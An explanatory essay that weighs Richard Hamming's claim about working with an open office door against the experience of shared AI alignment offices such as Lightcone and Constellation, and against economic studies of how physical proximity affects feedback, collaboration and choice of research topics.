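# Hamming's open-door advice and shared offices for AI alignment research

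## What did Hamming claim about open and closed doors?

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician who invented some of the first error-correcting codes, which let a computer find and repair mistakes in data. He ran the computing machines at Los Alamos at the end of the Second World War, then worked from 1946 to 1976 at Bell Laboratories, the telephone company AT&T's research arm. On 7 March 1986 he spoke to about 200 people at Bell Communications Research (Bellcore), a New Jersey company that grew out of the breakup of AT&T and employed many former Bell Labs staff. His fifty-minute talk, *You and Your Research* (1986), was about why so few scientists make significant contributions. The remark about office doors takes up one paragraph of the transcript, which J. F. Kaiser of Bellcore edited from the tape.

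The remark bears on whether alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, should work in shared offices. Some already work in spaces used by several AI safety organisations and independent researchers at once. The former Lightcone Offices in Berkeley were one such space. Constellation, also in Berkeley, is another, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406* describes it as a building that hosts much of the Bay Area's AI safety ecosystem. Neither office appears to have named Hamming as its model, so this report is applying his argument to them. Here, an open door means being available for unplanned conversation during working hours, and a closed door means working where colleagues cannot easily interrupt.

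### The passage and its caveats

Hamming said that people who work with their office doors closed get more done "today and tomorrow" and are more productive than most. But about ten years later, he said, they no longer quite know which problems are worth working on, and their effort has become "sort of tangential in importance". People with open doors get all kinds of interruptions, but they occasionally pick up clues about what the world is like and what might matter. He thought the people with closed doors worked on "slightly the wrong thing", but were far enough off to miss fame.

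If Hamming was right, it is hard for researchers to judge from experience whether to keep their doors open. They notice the work lost to an interruption the same afternoon, but the benefit, a better choice of problem, may take a decade to show.

Another part of the talk gives some reason to expect the opposite. Hendrik Bode, Hamming's department head, had told him that knowledge and productivity grow like compound interest. Hamming took this to mean that a person who works ten percent more than an equally able colleague will eventually produce more than twice as much. By that rule, the closed-door worker's extra hours should lead to a large advantage. Hamming replied that drive has to go in a sensible direction, and that he had friends at Bell Labs who worked as hard as he did, or harder, with little to show for it.

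*The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (Hamming, 1997), based on Hamming's later lecture course, compares a drunken sailor who takes every step in a random direction with someone who has a fixed goal. After n steps, the sailor's expected distance from the start is proportional to √n, while the other person's distance is proportional to n. Over 2,500 steps, the sailor gets about 50 steps away and the other person 2,500, so someone who lost half their steps to interruptions but kept a direction would still be far ahead. Hamming used this example to discuss having a vision of one's work and did not connect it to doors. Researchers who are only slightly off course also stray much less than the sailor, so an open door would help much less than these numbers suggest.

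Hamming said in 1986 that he could not prove cause and effect, because someone might object that "the closed door is symbolic of a closed mind", and to this he answered "I don't know". He did claim "a pretty good correlation" between working with the door open and ultimately doing important things. The objection matters a lot for anyone who wants to act on the advice, because if curious people leave their doors open and incurious people shut them, opening an incurious person's door only lets in noise.

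Even the correlation rests on thin evidence. Hamming did not say how many colleagues he had watched, how many of them kept their doors open, or how many broke the pattern. They all worked at one laboratory, in a period he thought exceptional, when scientists had emerged from a victorious war with unusual courage and had been "forced to have an open door". He was also remembering careers whose outcomes he already knew, and he judged success largely by recognition. Of the chemists he once ate lunch with, he noted that one became a department head and a member of the National Academy of Engineering, and that he had never heard the others' names mentioned in scientific circles. People who talk to everyone tend to become better known, so an open door could increase recognition without improving anyone's research.

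Hamming defended his method in a 1995 lecture, which the writer Gwern Branwen excerpts in an annotated edition of Hamming's *You And Your Research*. Hamming advised studying successes because a person who studies failures learns how to fail. That may be good advice for someone forming a personal style, but testing the door claim would also require studying the scientists who kept their doors open and achieved little, and his method leaves them out.

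His harshest example, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, has the same problem. The Institute gives eminent scholars an office and no duties, and Hamming believed it had ruined more good scientists than any institution had created. In the 1995 lecture he called it the supreme example of a closed door, where people kept elaborating the work that had made them famous. Branwen asks how much of this is regression to the mean. The Institute recruited people for exceptional achievements, and most of them would probably have done less remarkable work afterwards at any institution.

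Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory (the mathematics of communication), doesn't fit the correlation well. Hamming shared a large attic room with Shannon during his first months at Bell Labs. He thought it suspicious that information theory and his own coding theory came from the same place at the same time, and said the ideas were "in the atmosphere". But Shannon's colleagues regularly found his door closed, which was rare at Bell Labs, and according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Man in a Hurry* he worked out the details of information theory at night, after days spent on secret war projects. Hamming said in the 1995 lecture that he did his work on error-correcting codes at home, on his own time. Both men had excellent colleagues nearby but did much of the decisive work where those colleagues could not interrupt them. This fits Hamming's view that contact with colleagues helps with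 choosing a problem, but it gives little support to leaving the door open all day.

### What the conversations were for

Hamming explained how contact with colleagues helps more clearly in the question period after the talk than in the door passage. Asked about brainstorming, he said that organised sessions were seldom worthwhile. He preferred to take a half-formed idea to one capable person, explain what he thought he could see, and discuss it. He used "critical mass", a term from nuclear physics, for a group in which one remark sets off another. He called the people who spoil this "sound absorbers", meaning nice people who say yes to everything, so that new ideas die away instead of echoing. He thought that people with closed doors never get their ideas sharpened because they miss the moment when someone asks whether they have noticed something.

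He was choosy about whom he talked to. He stopped eating lunch with the mathematicians because he already knew a fair amount of mathematics and was learning little. He moved to the physics table to listen to William Shockley, Walter Brattain and John Bardeen, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor. After the prize and promotions had scattered the best of that group, he joined the chemists. He asked them what the important problems in their field were and, some weeks later, why they were not working on them. They stopped welcoming him. One of them, Dave McCall, told him months later that he had thought about the question all summer. McCall had not changed his research, but he considered the exercise well worthwhile.

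Much of this contact came from Hamming visiting other people's offices. He regularly went to see a colleague, Ed Gilbert, to ask questions, and came back stimulated. He was still making such visits in the 1980s at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, according to a reader who knew him there and commented on *You and Your Research*, a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport summarising the talk. The reader recalled that Hamming would come bustling in with a thought out of the blue, practise it on the blackboard, and then use it in his next lecture. The benefit to the visitor is clear, but the talk has much less about the burden on the person being visited, and a fair assessment of open doors would have to include both.

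The value of an overheard clue depends on what Hamming meant by an important problem, which was one that matters and has a reasonable line of attack. Nobody at Bell Labs had any idea how to begin on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, so nobody worked on them, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He thought most great scientists have 10 to 20 problems in mind that they are still looking for a way to attack. When a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else and pursue it.

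A chance remark can therefore supply the missing attack on a consequential question and make it worth working on now. Hamming drew this connection himself in a shorter article, *You and your research*, which Branwen dates to 1993. He wrote that people behind closed doors are less apt to hear the clue to the missing piece of one of their "list" problems. Such a remark helps this way only if the listener already has a list; otherwise it is an interruption.

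### Concentration

Hamming also valued long, undivided attention, which the door passage alone doesn't show. He believed that creative answers come out of the subconscious, and that the subconscious works on whatever has filled the day. He advised keeping one's attention centred on the problem, keeping the subconscious "starved" of other material, and waiting for the answer to arrive some morning. An office where people talk about a dozen topics in a morning would seem to supply much of the other material he wanted to keep out.

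He also set aside time each week to think about which problems to work on. From Friday lunchtime onwards he allowed himself only "great thoughts", such as what role computers would play at AT&T or how they would change science. He said he committed 10% of his time to this, which is half a day in a five-day week. In 1986 he spoke of *discussing* great thoughts after lunch, so these afternoons were at least partly spent in conversation. In the later book he wrote of thinking them, and admitted that he still answered the telephone and signed the occasional letter.

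This habit complicates the case for the open door. Hamming used it to work out where computing was heading and whether his own work was heading the same way, which is close to the benefit he credited to being interruptible. He said that early in his career he had believed the important work was in one area but spent the week working in another. A researcher who shuts the door for four and a half days and spends the remaining half day on that question might avoid much of this drift away from important work. Hamming kept his door open and also set aside the time, and he never tried to separate the effects of the two.

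Hamming made a similar point when asked about library work. He described a very clever colleague who read everything and could supply any reference, and predicted that no effect would ever be named after him, because people who constantly read others' work come to think as those others did. Hamming recommended reading to find out what the problems are, getting one of them reasonably clear, and then refusing to look at any answers until one has thought it through. Once error-correcting codes, his own specialty, were well launched, he stopped reading papers on them to force himself into something new. He was worried about conformity pressure, the pull to adopt the views and research topics of the people around one. He raised this worry about books and journals but not about lunch with colleagues, although colleagues can supply ready-made answers at least as fast as a library can.

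### The later wording

Hamming gave versions of the talk for years, and the door passage changed over time. In the 1993 article, people with open doors get less done "each day". In the 1997 book, people with closed doors get more done "per year", which implies that an open door reduces output considerably more than "today and tomorrow" had suggested. Hamming also dropped the ten-year interval from the book, writing only that the drift comes "later". The book is the source of the often-repeated phrase "slightly the wrong problems", and of the blunter statement that people with open doors tend to work on the right ones.

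He still claimed only a correlation. But where he had said "I don't know" in 1986, he now suspected that an open mind and an open door each lead to the other. If so, the door is partly a cause, and opening it should do some good even for someone not naturally inclined to. He offered no new observations, so the change seems to be in his confidence.

The two texts are easy to confuse. Farnam Street's copy of *You and Your Research* and a booklet of the same title on the website of the University of Texas's McCombs School of Business both print the book chapter, including its reference to "the previous 29 chapters", even though they are headed "Bellcore, 7 March 1986". The Naval Postgraduate School gives the chapter's opening words under Hamming's lecture of 6 June 1995, *You and Your Research*.

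### How often anyone came through the door

Newport reduced the passage to an instruction to keep your door open, and his readers soon asked how that could fit with deep focus, or long uninterrupted concentration on one problem. One commenter replied that the conflict is mostly modern. At Bell Labs in the 1960s and 1970s, the commenter argued, an open door might have meant one or two visits a day from a very smart colleague, which is orders of magnitude less distraction than networked computers bring. That figure is a guess, but if it is roughly right, Hamming was comparing no visits with a couple of good ones, and his remark has little bearing on a day of constant messages.

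People at Bell Labs met in the corridor as well as at their desks. *Open or Closed* (2014), a short blog essay on Hamming's remark, quotes Jon Gertner, a historian of Bell Labs, who wrote that it was almost impossible to walk the length of the building's long corridor without running into acquaintances, problems and ideas. These encounters happened when people were already on their feet, so they interrupted less concentration than a knock on the door would have.

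Another of Newport's commenters points out that knocking on a door takes a little effort, and that this effort is useful. Someone who thinks for three more minutes before getting up often solves the problem alone, and someone who does get up has had to work out how to explain it. Sending a chat message takes almost no effort, so chat filters out far fewer trivial questions. The same commenter doubts that email can replace corridor conversations, since people often do not know whom to write to.

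Lynagh, who publishes a newsletter about his technical projects, objects to another way of stretching the advice, which is to treat working in public online as an open door. Hamming's door opened onto Bell Labs, where a colleague walking past could see half-finished work and point out that you were using a tool wrong. An online audience sees only what the author has already tidied up. It is also easier to weigh advice from people whose work you know. Lynagh ends up asking how to eat in the Bell Labs cafeteria instead of how to work more in public. A shared alignment office that selects its members is closer to that cafeteria than any public forum is, though its members bring their chat channels with them.

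## What happened when alignment researchers shared offices?

The Lightcone Offices were close to such a cafeteria, with free food and a selected membership. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, opened them in Berkeley in August 2021. They were for people working on threats to humanity's survival, mainly from AI, and for the overlapping communities of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who try to reason better. The organisations FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. About 500 to 600 people, including guests, used the space before it closed on 24 March 2023.

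### Why Lightcone closed its offices

*Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who helped run the offices, gives the costs and their reasons for closing. Rent was $70,000 a month, food and drink about $35,000, and contractors about $5,000. With roughly $75,000 a year in staff time, the total was about $1.4 million a year. Costs were higher for the five or six months when Lightcone rented two floors, and the team later guessed that it had spent about $3 million in total.

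Habryka's main reason was that he no longer trusted the community the offices served. He had assumed that this community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, and so was worth helping to grow. He was already doubting this when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent effective altruist, and FTX's charitable fund had given money to Lightcone. Habryka thought the fraud at FTX was not far out of line with how the wider community behaved. He also suspected that people worried about AI had sped up its development, partly by helping to create the leading AI companies.

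Hamming had said that drive must go in a sensible direction, and Habryka feared that a whole field was going in a bad direction. If he was right, an office that makes everyone more productive does harm. But a grant that let the same people work alone at home would also do harm, so this reason for closing the office isn't much evidence about whether alignment researchers should keep their doors open.

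Pace gave several reasons. He thought few new projects had come from collaborations in the offices, except between people with a long history together. He felt members did little to help one another grow, though he named exceptions, including a series of maths talks and the teams working on shard theory, an account of how trained systems come to have values. He also found an office hard to experiment with, because the people running it have mostly promised to provide desks and not interfere.

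This is disappointing for anyone who expects chance meetings to start projects, but it is one organiser's impression, and Pace gave no count of projects. Before the closure he interviewed the leaders of the three resident organisations and 13 other members, for about 45 minutes each, and learned of good effects he had not known about, but he didn't list them. Hamming's claim was also about which problems people choose, and a lunch conversation can change what someone works on without producing a joint paper. Hamming expected the benefit to show after about ten years, and the offices were open for less than two.

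One member gave a much more favourable account. They had worked there over a summer during SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, and estimated that having so many researchers to talk to made them learn alignment more than three times as fast as they would have with no alignment researchers around. Much of that gain might have come from having a few knowledgeable people to ask. Pace had doubts about the programme. Many of its participants used the offices for two and a half months, and he would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop and then invest in a smaller number.

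### Whom to let in

The membership rules affected which conversations people could overhear. Pace wrote that over the last year he had mostly admitted people in good standing with the community, such as those with major funders or widely read research. He was not aware of great work by a growing share of them. One member told him they often could not tell whether a newcomer was really interested in some research or trying to learn how to be rewarded, because both kinds asked similar questions.

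Habryka regretted a different part of the selection. He had felt strong social pressure to keep out interesting but slightly awkward people, gave in to it, and later thought this was probably a terrible mistake. If an open door is valuable because it brings clues one wouldn't have found alone, keeping these people out made the place more pleasant but lost much of that value.

Another resident, who had worked in the offices since shortly after they opened, advised that at least 60–70% of members in any similar space should want to understand agents (systems that pursue goals), as opposed to mainly wanting to avert catastrophe. A similar majority should be working hard to improve themselves or others. The resident wanted very few people whose main job was strategy, forecasting or building up the field, because conversations at Lightcone had drifted to those topics far too often. The resident's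 explanation, which was close to Hamming's "critical mass", was that it takes fewer people to sustain a conversation on an accessible topic, so strategy crowds out technical work even when strategists are a minority.

The resident also thought the entry criteria should exclude some competent, high-status people, since otherwise the office selects for status. Charging for desks might help too, because when desks are free the organisers always have to turn many people away. The resident thought this gatekeeping had burned out the Lightcone team.

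One reader strongly disagreed with selecting for an interest in agents, arguing that it would lock in one way of doing safety research. Another accepted it for a single small office but defended the strategists, arguing that without anyone to work out how the technical work reduces the overall risk, researchers may miss better approaches and not realise that their own work is useless. This is very close to Hamming's worry about people who work behind closed doors. The drift towards strategy may therefore have partly served the purpose of an open door, although Hamming spent only half a day a week on such questions, while the resident was complaining that strategy had become the default topic of conversation.

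### Lighthaven

Lightcone's later venue, Lighthaven, is a campus of about 30,000 square feet on the site of a former hotel in Berkeley. It mainly hosts conferences and residential programmes. When a reader asked how it differed from the offices that Lightcone had considered possibly harmful, the Lightcone team replied that Lighthaven has only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, while the offices gave more than 100 people near-permanent access. Lightcone also now charges for most things, which it says has made the social dynamics less sycophantic. In 2025, Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million to run and brought in about $3.2 million.

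The reply also described Lighthaven as more curated and less insular, because its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities. Pace had written in 2023 that he would prefer something like an ongoing festival, perhaps with a small office for independent alignment researchers, and Lighthaven is fairly close to that. Lightcone still brought people together in person, but it had moved from daily contact among the same hundred people to occasional contact among a more varied crowd.

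### Constellation in 2026

Constellation, by contrast, has become a larger shared office. It is a nonprofit that also trains researchers and helps new organisations start, and bringing people together is one of its four strategies. Its job adverts suggest steady growth. An older advert, *Program Manager, Community*, gives a figure of over 100 people a week. *Program Coordinator (UX)*, from June 2026, gives over 200, and *Program Coordinator (analysis-focused)*, on Constellation's own site, gives over 250. Constellation says these people come from dozens of AI safety organisations. Staff help decide whom to admit, partly by judging each applicant's theory of change, meaning how their work is supposed to reduce the risk.

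Much of the contact happens at meals and talks, including a weekly seminar series with outside speakers. The *Visiting Fellowship* hosts researchers for three to six months and pays for their housing, travel, and weekday lunches and dinners. Fellows are expected to be in the building at least three days a week on average, but they choose their own hours and no activity is mandatory, so they can be hard to find outside lunch.

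Other programmes bring in newcomers. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes the first Generator Residency, a three-month programme that Constellation ran with Kairos for people who build tools, run workshops or help new organisations. Constellation's five-month *Astra Fellowship* pairs fellows with mentors, and over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That is a good result for a training programme, but many fellows might have found such jobs anyway, and the figure doesn't show whether they work on better problems as a result.

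Constellation makes the claim closest to Hamming's on its fundraising page, where it says that many researchers report doing better research, or even changing direction, as a result of collaborating there. It also says that some papers exist only because their authors met there. It does not say how many researchers or papers it means, or name the papers. Sam Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, says that speaking with researchers at Constellation was essential to forming his views on how AI could become dangerous and which safety research to prioritise. This is the kind of benefit Hamming described, but it is one testimonial that Constellation chose for its own website.

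Counting the researchers who changed direction would help, but it wouldn't show why they changed. Someone who does so after six months of shared lunches might have heard a clue to a more important problem, or drifted towards whatever the people at the table were doing. Telling these apart would require knowing what researchers moved from and to, and how the new work turned out. Constellation is recruiting someone to interview its users and measure its impact, so it may be able to collect some of this information.

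### What people talk about there

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* is a physicist's December 2025 account of two weeks with one of the organisations based at Constellation. The visitor was told that 15 to 20 safety organisations worked in the building, many of them small groups tackling one specific problem. The visitor deliberately sat at different tables and found the conversations wonderfully open. Most were about people's work, though they occasionally turned to consciousness or the differences between Mandarin and Cantonese. The visitor also met people from Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration.

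Hamming deliberately moved from the mathematicians' table to the physicists', and it seems to have worked. But asking a naive question carries little risk for a guest on a two-week visit, and more for someone who needs the same people's good opinion to get their next job. The visitor's days at the Alignment Research Center itself, which does unusually theoretical work, involved arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard about combinatorics problems. This was planned work within one team, and it could have happened in a building with no other organisations.

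In a 2024 exchange, someone who had spent time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group on humanity's long-term prospects that closed that year, compared it with Constellation. They imagined somebody turning up at each place with a model of how aliens might build artificial general intelligence. At Constellation, they thought, people would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch, ask how it would help, and go back to work. At the Oxford institute, it might have led to a three-hour whiteboard session with four people, ending with someone offering to draft a paper. They also thought that questioning whether the risk from AI was real would have been more acceptable in Oxford.

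They hadn't visited Constellation for a while, and they didn't think it necessarily should change. They saw real advantages in a culture that focuses on the most important things, even though it produces fewer very novel ideas.

A researcher who works at Constellation replied that job descriptions explain most of the difference. The institute paid people to pursue any topic they liked, while most people at Constellation are employed to do something else. The researcher agreed that the cultures also differed, and said Constellation might currently be the best place in the world to get good answers about the aliens. The first writer still thought jobs mattered mainly through their effect on the culture, since people with other duties at the Oxford institute had often made time for big open questions.

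I can't distinguish between these two explanations from the exchange alone, but the one about jobs matters a good deal for Hamming's advice.

A clue is most useful to a researcher who can drop their current work to follow it. A researcher whose employer or funder has already settled the year's project may hear the same clue over lunch but be unable to act on it.

Researchers can also pick up such clues without being in the office every day. In 2024 a researcher who had been away from the Bay Area since the previous September planned to spend a few weeks at Constellation, partly to absorb how the field had changed. They decided it was more productive to ask on its Slack channel. Members replied that there was now more work on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned, on testing for dangerous capabilities, and on information security. Such a list is useful and quick to write, but a newcomer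 mostly learns from it what everyone else has already decided is important.

### Conformity pressure

Habryka reported in his messages about the closure that many alignment researchers found it hard to think clearly in the Berkeley environment. Many had told him they had better thoughts after leaving or getting some distance from the core of the community, though he did not know whether evidence would bear this out. When a reader asked why this might happen, one answer was a status hierarchy with high stakes and unclear rules, in which people felt they had to hold certain views to get by. Scarcer funding after FTX had made this worse.

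If these reports are right, the people who moved away from their colleagues thought better, which is the opposite of what Hamming predicted. But they had all spent time in Berkeley first, and may have been using what they had learned there. That would fit Hamming's advice to stop reading once a problem is clear.

*The Seeker's Game* (2023) describes in more detail how the pressure feels. Its author visited Berkeley in February 2023, formally interviewed fewer than ten people, and talked more casually with about 30. Most were involved in alignment. The author turned the experiences of around ten of them into short anonymous stories, choosing some because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, and asked the interviewees to correct the stories.

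In two stories, researchers keep quiet even though they are surrounded by people worth talking to. In one, a young safety researcher avoids asking stupid questions because he fears that possible mentors and collaborators will dismiss him. In the other, a researcher keeps half-formed ideas to himself because people's first instinct is to tear them down. For an idea that needs refining, people who do this are at least as bad as the "sound absorbers" Hamming complained about, who agree with everything.

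The interviewees later said whether they still stood by their stories. Of the six about self-censorship at work, they withdrew two, weakened their support for three, and left only the one about half-formed ideas unchanged. This might mean the pressure is milder than it feels to a newcomer, or that people get used to it. The sample is too small and selective to show how common any of this is, and the stories concern the Berkeley community as a whole, not one office.

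The two are hard to separate, however. A commenter who had spent several short working stays in Berkeley wrote that at nearly every social event they attended, more than a quarter of the guests worked in their office. They had not found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington. Hamming could eat with someone else after annoying the chemists at lunch, but disagreeing with a colleague is riskier when that colleague is also part of most of one's social life.

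In a larger set of interviews, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), AI safety experts also commonly named insularity and too little independent thought among the field's mistakes. *AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble* argues that centring the field on Berkeley and San Francisco produces an unusually bad monoculture, which filters out people with different political and professional instincts.

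Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* connects this to the choice of research topics, arguing that a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities because funders and researchers live and work in the same handful of buildings. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which examines the internal parts of AI models to work out how they compute their answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. His complaint is at least as much about money and prestige as about shared offices, and closing an office would not remove those influences.

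Still, the article points to a drawback that Hamming did not consider. Researchers who work alone and choose slightly the wrong problems will probably go wrong in different ways, and some may turn out to have been right. Those who eat lunch together every day may all make the same mistake. An open door could improve the average choice of problem but leave the field with fewer independent attempts, and that loss outweighs the gain if nobody yet knows which approach to alignment will work.

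Defenders of close communities think shared assumptions are useful. *aog's Shortform* argues that they let people develop ideas that make sense within the group but would look odd to outsiders, which makes novel progress more likely. One of its examples is the cluster around Constellation, Anthropic and the research organisations Redwood and METR, which works on practical safety techniques. Transformer also reports that insularity saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years elsewhere.

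Some readers of *The Seeker's Game* defended the high standards. In one of its stories, a man rewrites his free-flowing ideas with citations and explicit arguments before posting them on LessWrong, because he expects people to dismiss them otherwise. One reader was proud of a community that pushes people to do this, and another pointed out that writing out the argument can reveal that the idea makes no sense. That is a good reason to be strict about what people publish, but a weaker reason to be strict over lunch, where Hamming brought ideas he could not yet defend.

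No alignment writer appears to have cited Hamming's door passage in this debate, for or against shared offices.

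## What do workplace studies show about contact and output?

Economists and management researchers have tested several of Hamming's guesses, mostly in non-research offices. Their results support the first part of his remark fairly well, since people who sit among colleagues tend to get less done in the short term. The results also show that neighbours change what researchers work on, but it is much less clear that the change is for the better.

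### Less output now, more later

The best evidence on the trade-off comes from software engineering. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) follows engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two headquarters buildings about ten minutes' walk apart. Whether a team sat together often depended on whether there was a free desk near the others when someone joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home and this difference stopped mattering, so the researchers could compare how much each group changed.

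The study counted the written comments engineers received on their code, which colleagues at this firm must review online before it goes live. Engineers whose teams sat together received 23.9% more comments per program than those on split teams, and most of the gap vanished when the offices closed. The estimated effect of sitting together was 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from outside the team showed no such change, which makes it less likely that differences in the teams' work explain the gap. Engineers who sat together also asked 48% more follow-up questions.

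Working near colleagues mainly benefited people with a lot to learn. Engineers who were young or new to the firm lost the most feedback when they no longer worked near their colleagues. Women lost 3.7 comments per program and men about one, partly because women asked fewer people for feedback when they could not ask in person. There was no detectable effect on feedback for engineers who were neither young nor new.

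Sitting with their teams lowered senior engineers' own output. While the offices were open, those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month than those who didn't, at a firm where engineers typically wrote about two a month in the main code base. The gap closed when everyone worked from home. It returned when the firm asked for three days a week in the office. Engineers with teammates nearby then wrote 11.7% fewer programs, and the loss was again among experienced engineers. When the researchers presented their findings at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home, and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

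Engineers who had sat with their teams still wrote better code during the closures, when everyone was remote and feedback levels had evened out. They were 3.1 percentage points less likely than engineers from split teams to introduce a bug so serious that the firm had to undo the change at once. Other employers also seem to have valued their skills. By the end of the closures, almost a quarter of them had left for better jobs, compared with a sixth of engineers from split teams.

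The evidence on pay is weaker. In the 2023 abstract, Emanuel and colleagues reported that sitting near coworkers reduced pay rises at first and increased them later, which would fit Hamming's remark. But in the 2026 revision they report that total pay was similar on both kinds of team, before and after the closures, so relying on the earlier result would be unwise.

Contact reduced some people's output at first and raised other people's later. Hamming's open-door scientist gives up time and eventually gets a better career. At the retailer, senior engineers gave up the time, while the benefit went to their junior colleagues and the firms that hired those colleagues away. These findings give experienced alignment researchers little reason to take a desk in a shared office for the sake of their own work, but they are much more encouraging for someone running a fellowship in the same building.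 While the retailer's offices were closed, less than a third of the engineers it hired were under 29, compared with over half before and afterwards. If AI safety organisations responded to remote work in the same way, newcomers would find it harder to enter the field.

Code review mostly improves how well someone does a task they already have, so the study provides little evidence about how people choose problems. Its most relevant measure is how often engineers added files that someone deleted within six months, either because the code was messy or because the firm had abandoned the feature. In the three-day period, engineers on teams based in the same place added such files 2.2 percentage points less often, against an average of 15%. Some of that difference may come from engineers avoiding work on slightly the wrong thing, but the measure doesn't distinguish files deleted because the idea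 was bad from those deleted because the code was bad.

The engineers also had good reason to talk to their teammates, but a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as living several states away. One distant member reduced feedback between the teammates who still sat together by 14.5%, because the whole team then tended to meet by video. A shared alignment office is supposed to create contact between people who have no project in common, so a university campus is a better comparison.

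### New neighbours in Paris

From 1997, the Jussieu campus in Paris spent 17 years moving its laboratories to remove asbestos from the buildings. Labs often had to move at short notice and had little say in where they went. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used these moves and data on about 39,500 publications to compare the same pairs of labs before and after they became neighbours. The moves were not truly random, but he found no sign that pairs had begun collaborating more before they came together.

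Two labs were 3.5 times as likely to publish together once they were in the same building, though only 0.4% of lab pairs published together in any given year. The increase came mainly from labs that had previously shared few keywords or references. Labs that already read the same literature gained little, presumably because they knew about each other anyway. Moving neighbours apart again had no clear effect on how often they collaborated. Clancy discusses Catalini's results in his newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* and argues that being close matters a lot for starting relationships but much less once they have formed.

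In Paris, joint papers didn't begin to rise until two or more years after a move. The Lightcone Offices were open for 19 months, so Pace's impression that they had produced few new collaborations is roughly what one would expect even if they were working well. This is only a partial defence, though, because alignment researchers often publish faster than French laboratories.

Catalini also found that neighbouring labs influenced what each other studied. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, labs were 20% more similar in the references they cited, even excluding papers they wrote together. Labs that moved apart came to cite less similar references. He opens the article with two Nobel-winning economists, Robert Solow and Paul Samuelson. Solow had expected to make a career in statistics and econometrics, but his office was near Samuelson's, and their regular conversations drew him towards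 mainstream economics.

This is good evidence that contact changes what researchers work on. But it doesn't show whether they changed because they heard about a more important problem or because they gave in to pressure to conform. The same uncertainty applies to the researchers who changed direction at Constellation.

Citations help a little in telling these apart. Papers that neighbouring labs wrote together were 1.36 times as likely to end up in the most-cited quarter, and the very successful ones came mainly from pairs of labs with little in common beforehand. Poorly cited papers may also have become more common, though that estimate is too noisy to rely on. These figures cover only joint papers, so they don't show whether a lab's independent work improved after its neighbours influenced it.

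These studies also raise doubts about offices that only admit people from one community. Alignment researchers in Berkeley read the same forums and go to the same parties, so they are more like the Paris labs that gained little from moving together. On this evidence, the most valuable desk neighbor would be someone from a field whose papers nobody else in the building reads.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) gives a further reason for modest expectations. It examines professors who change institution, which replaces nearly all their neighbours at once. The clearest change was in whom they wrote with. Their output and citations stayed close to their earlier path, and the novelty of their research hardly changed. This is compatible with Catalini's results, because researchers can move to a different subject without their work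 becoming more novel. But it suggests that established researchers can change their surroundings completely and still do much the same kind of work.

### Research at a distance

Remote research would be a useful test of Hamming's claim because it removes most chance encounters. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025) shows that institutions still write fewer preprints together the further apart they are, with collaboration falling as a power of the distance.

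*Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) summarises a finding by Lin and colleagues that remote collaborations were less likely to produce disruptive papers. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Lin and colleagues explain the result by saying that remote teams concentrate more on technical tasks than on conceptual ones. This would fit Hamming's advice well, since it suggests that people can carry out a project from anywhere but need to be together to work out what the project should be.

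However, a team may work remotely because its task was technical to begin with. The disruption measure is also disputed. An influential 2019 paper used disruption scores to argue that small teams disrupt science while large ones develop it, but *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes most of the small teams' apparent advantage to how the scores work. That dispute is about team size, so it doesn't refute the finding about distance, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on that finding.

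### Twenty metres

Sharing a building may not bring people close enough. In *Proximate (Co-)Working*, Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023) studied 251 start-ups that rented offices in a five-storey American co-working building between 2014 and 2017. The building's managers gave each vacant office to a firm from a waiting list, so firms had little control over who their neighbours were. The researchers checked whether a firm adopted web tools, such as error-tracking software, that a neighbour already used.

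Firms within 20 metres' walking distance of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt a tool from one another. Beyond 20 metres, firms on the same floor were no more likely to do so than firms on different floors. Kitchens and other common areas extended the range. According to NBER's short research summary, *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, firms 21 to 30 metres apart were over 4 points more likely to adopt a tool if they had access to a common area, and no more likely if they didn't.

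The effect was stronger when there were many tools to choose from or when the firm had never used that type of tool, and it disappeared when there were few options. That makes sense if neighbours were passing on experience that is hard to get from a web search. Being close also raised adoption more between firms in different markets (3.7 points) than between firms in similar markets (about 1.4 points).

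The building held a lunch every Friday for about 250 people, and staff recorded the order in which people arrived. Firms learned the most from neighbours who were unlike them and whom they also met at these lunches. But neighbours who were unlike each other were, if anything, less likely to arrive together, so people seem to have preferred the company of those they had least to learn from. Hamming went against this tendency when he left the mathematicians' table, but a floor plan probably won't get everyone to do the same.

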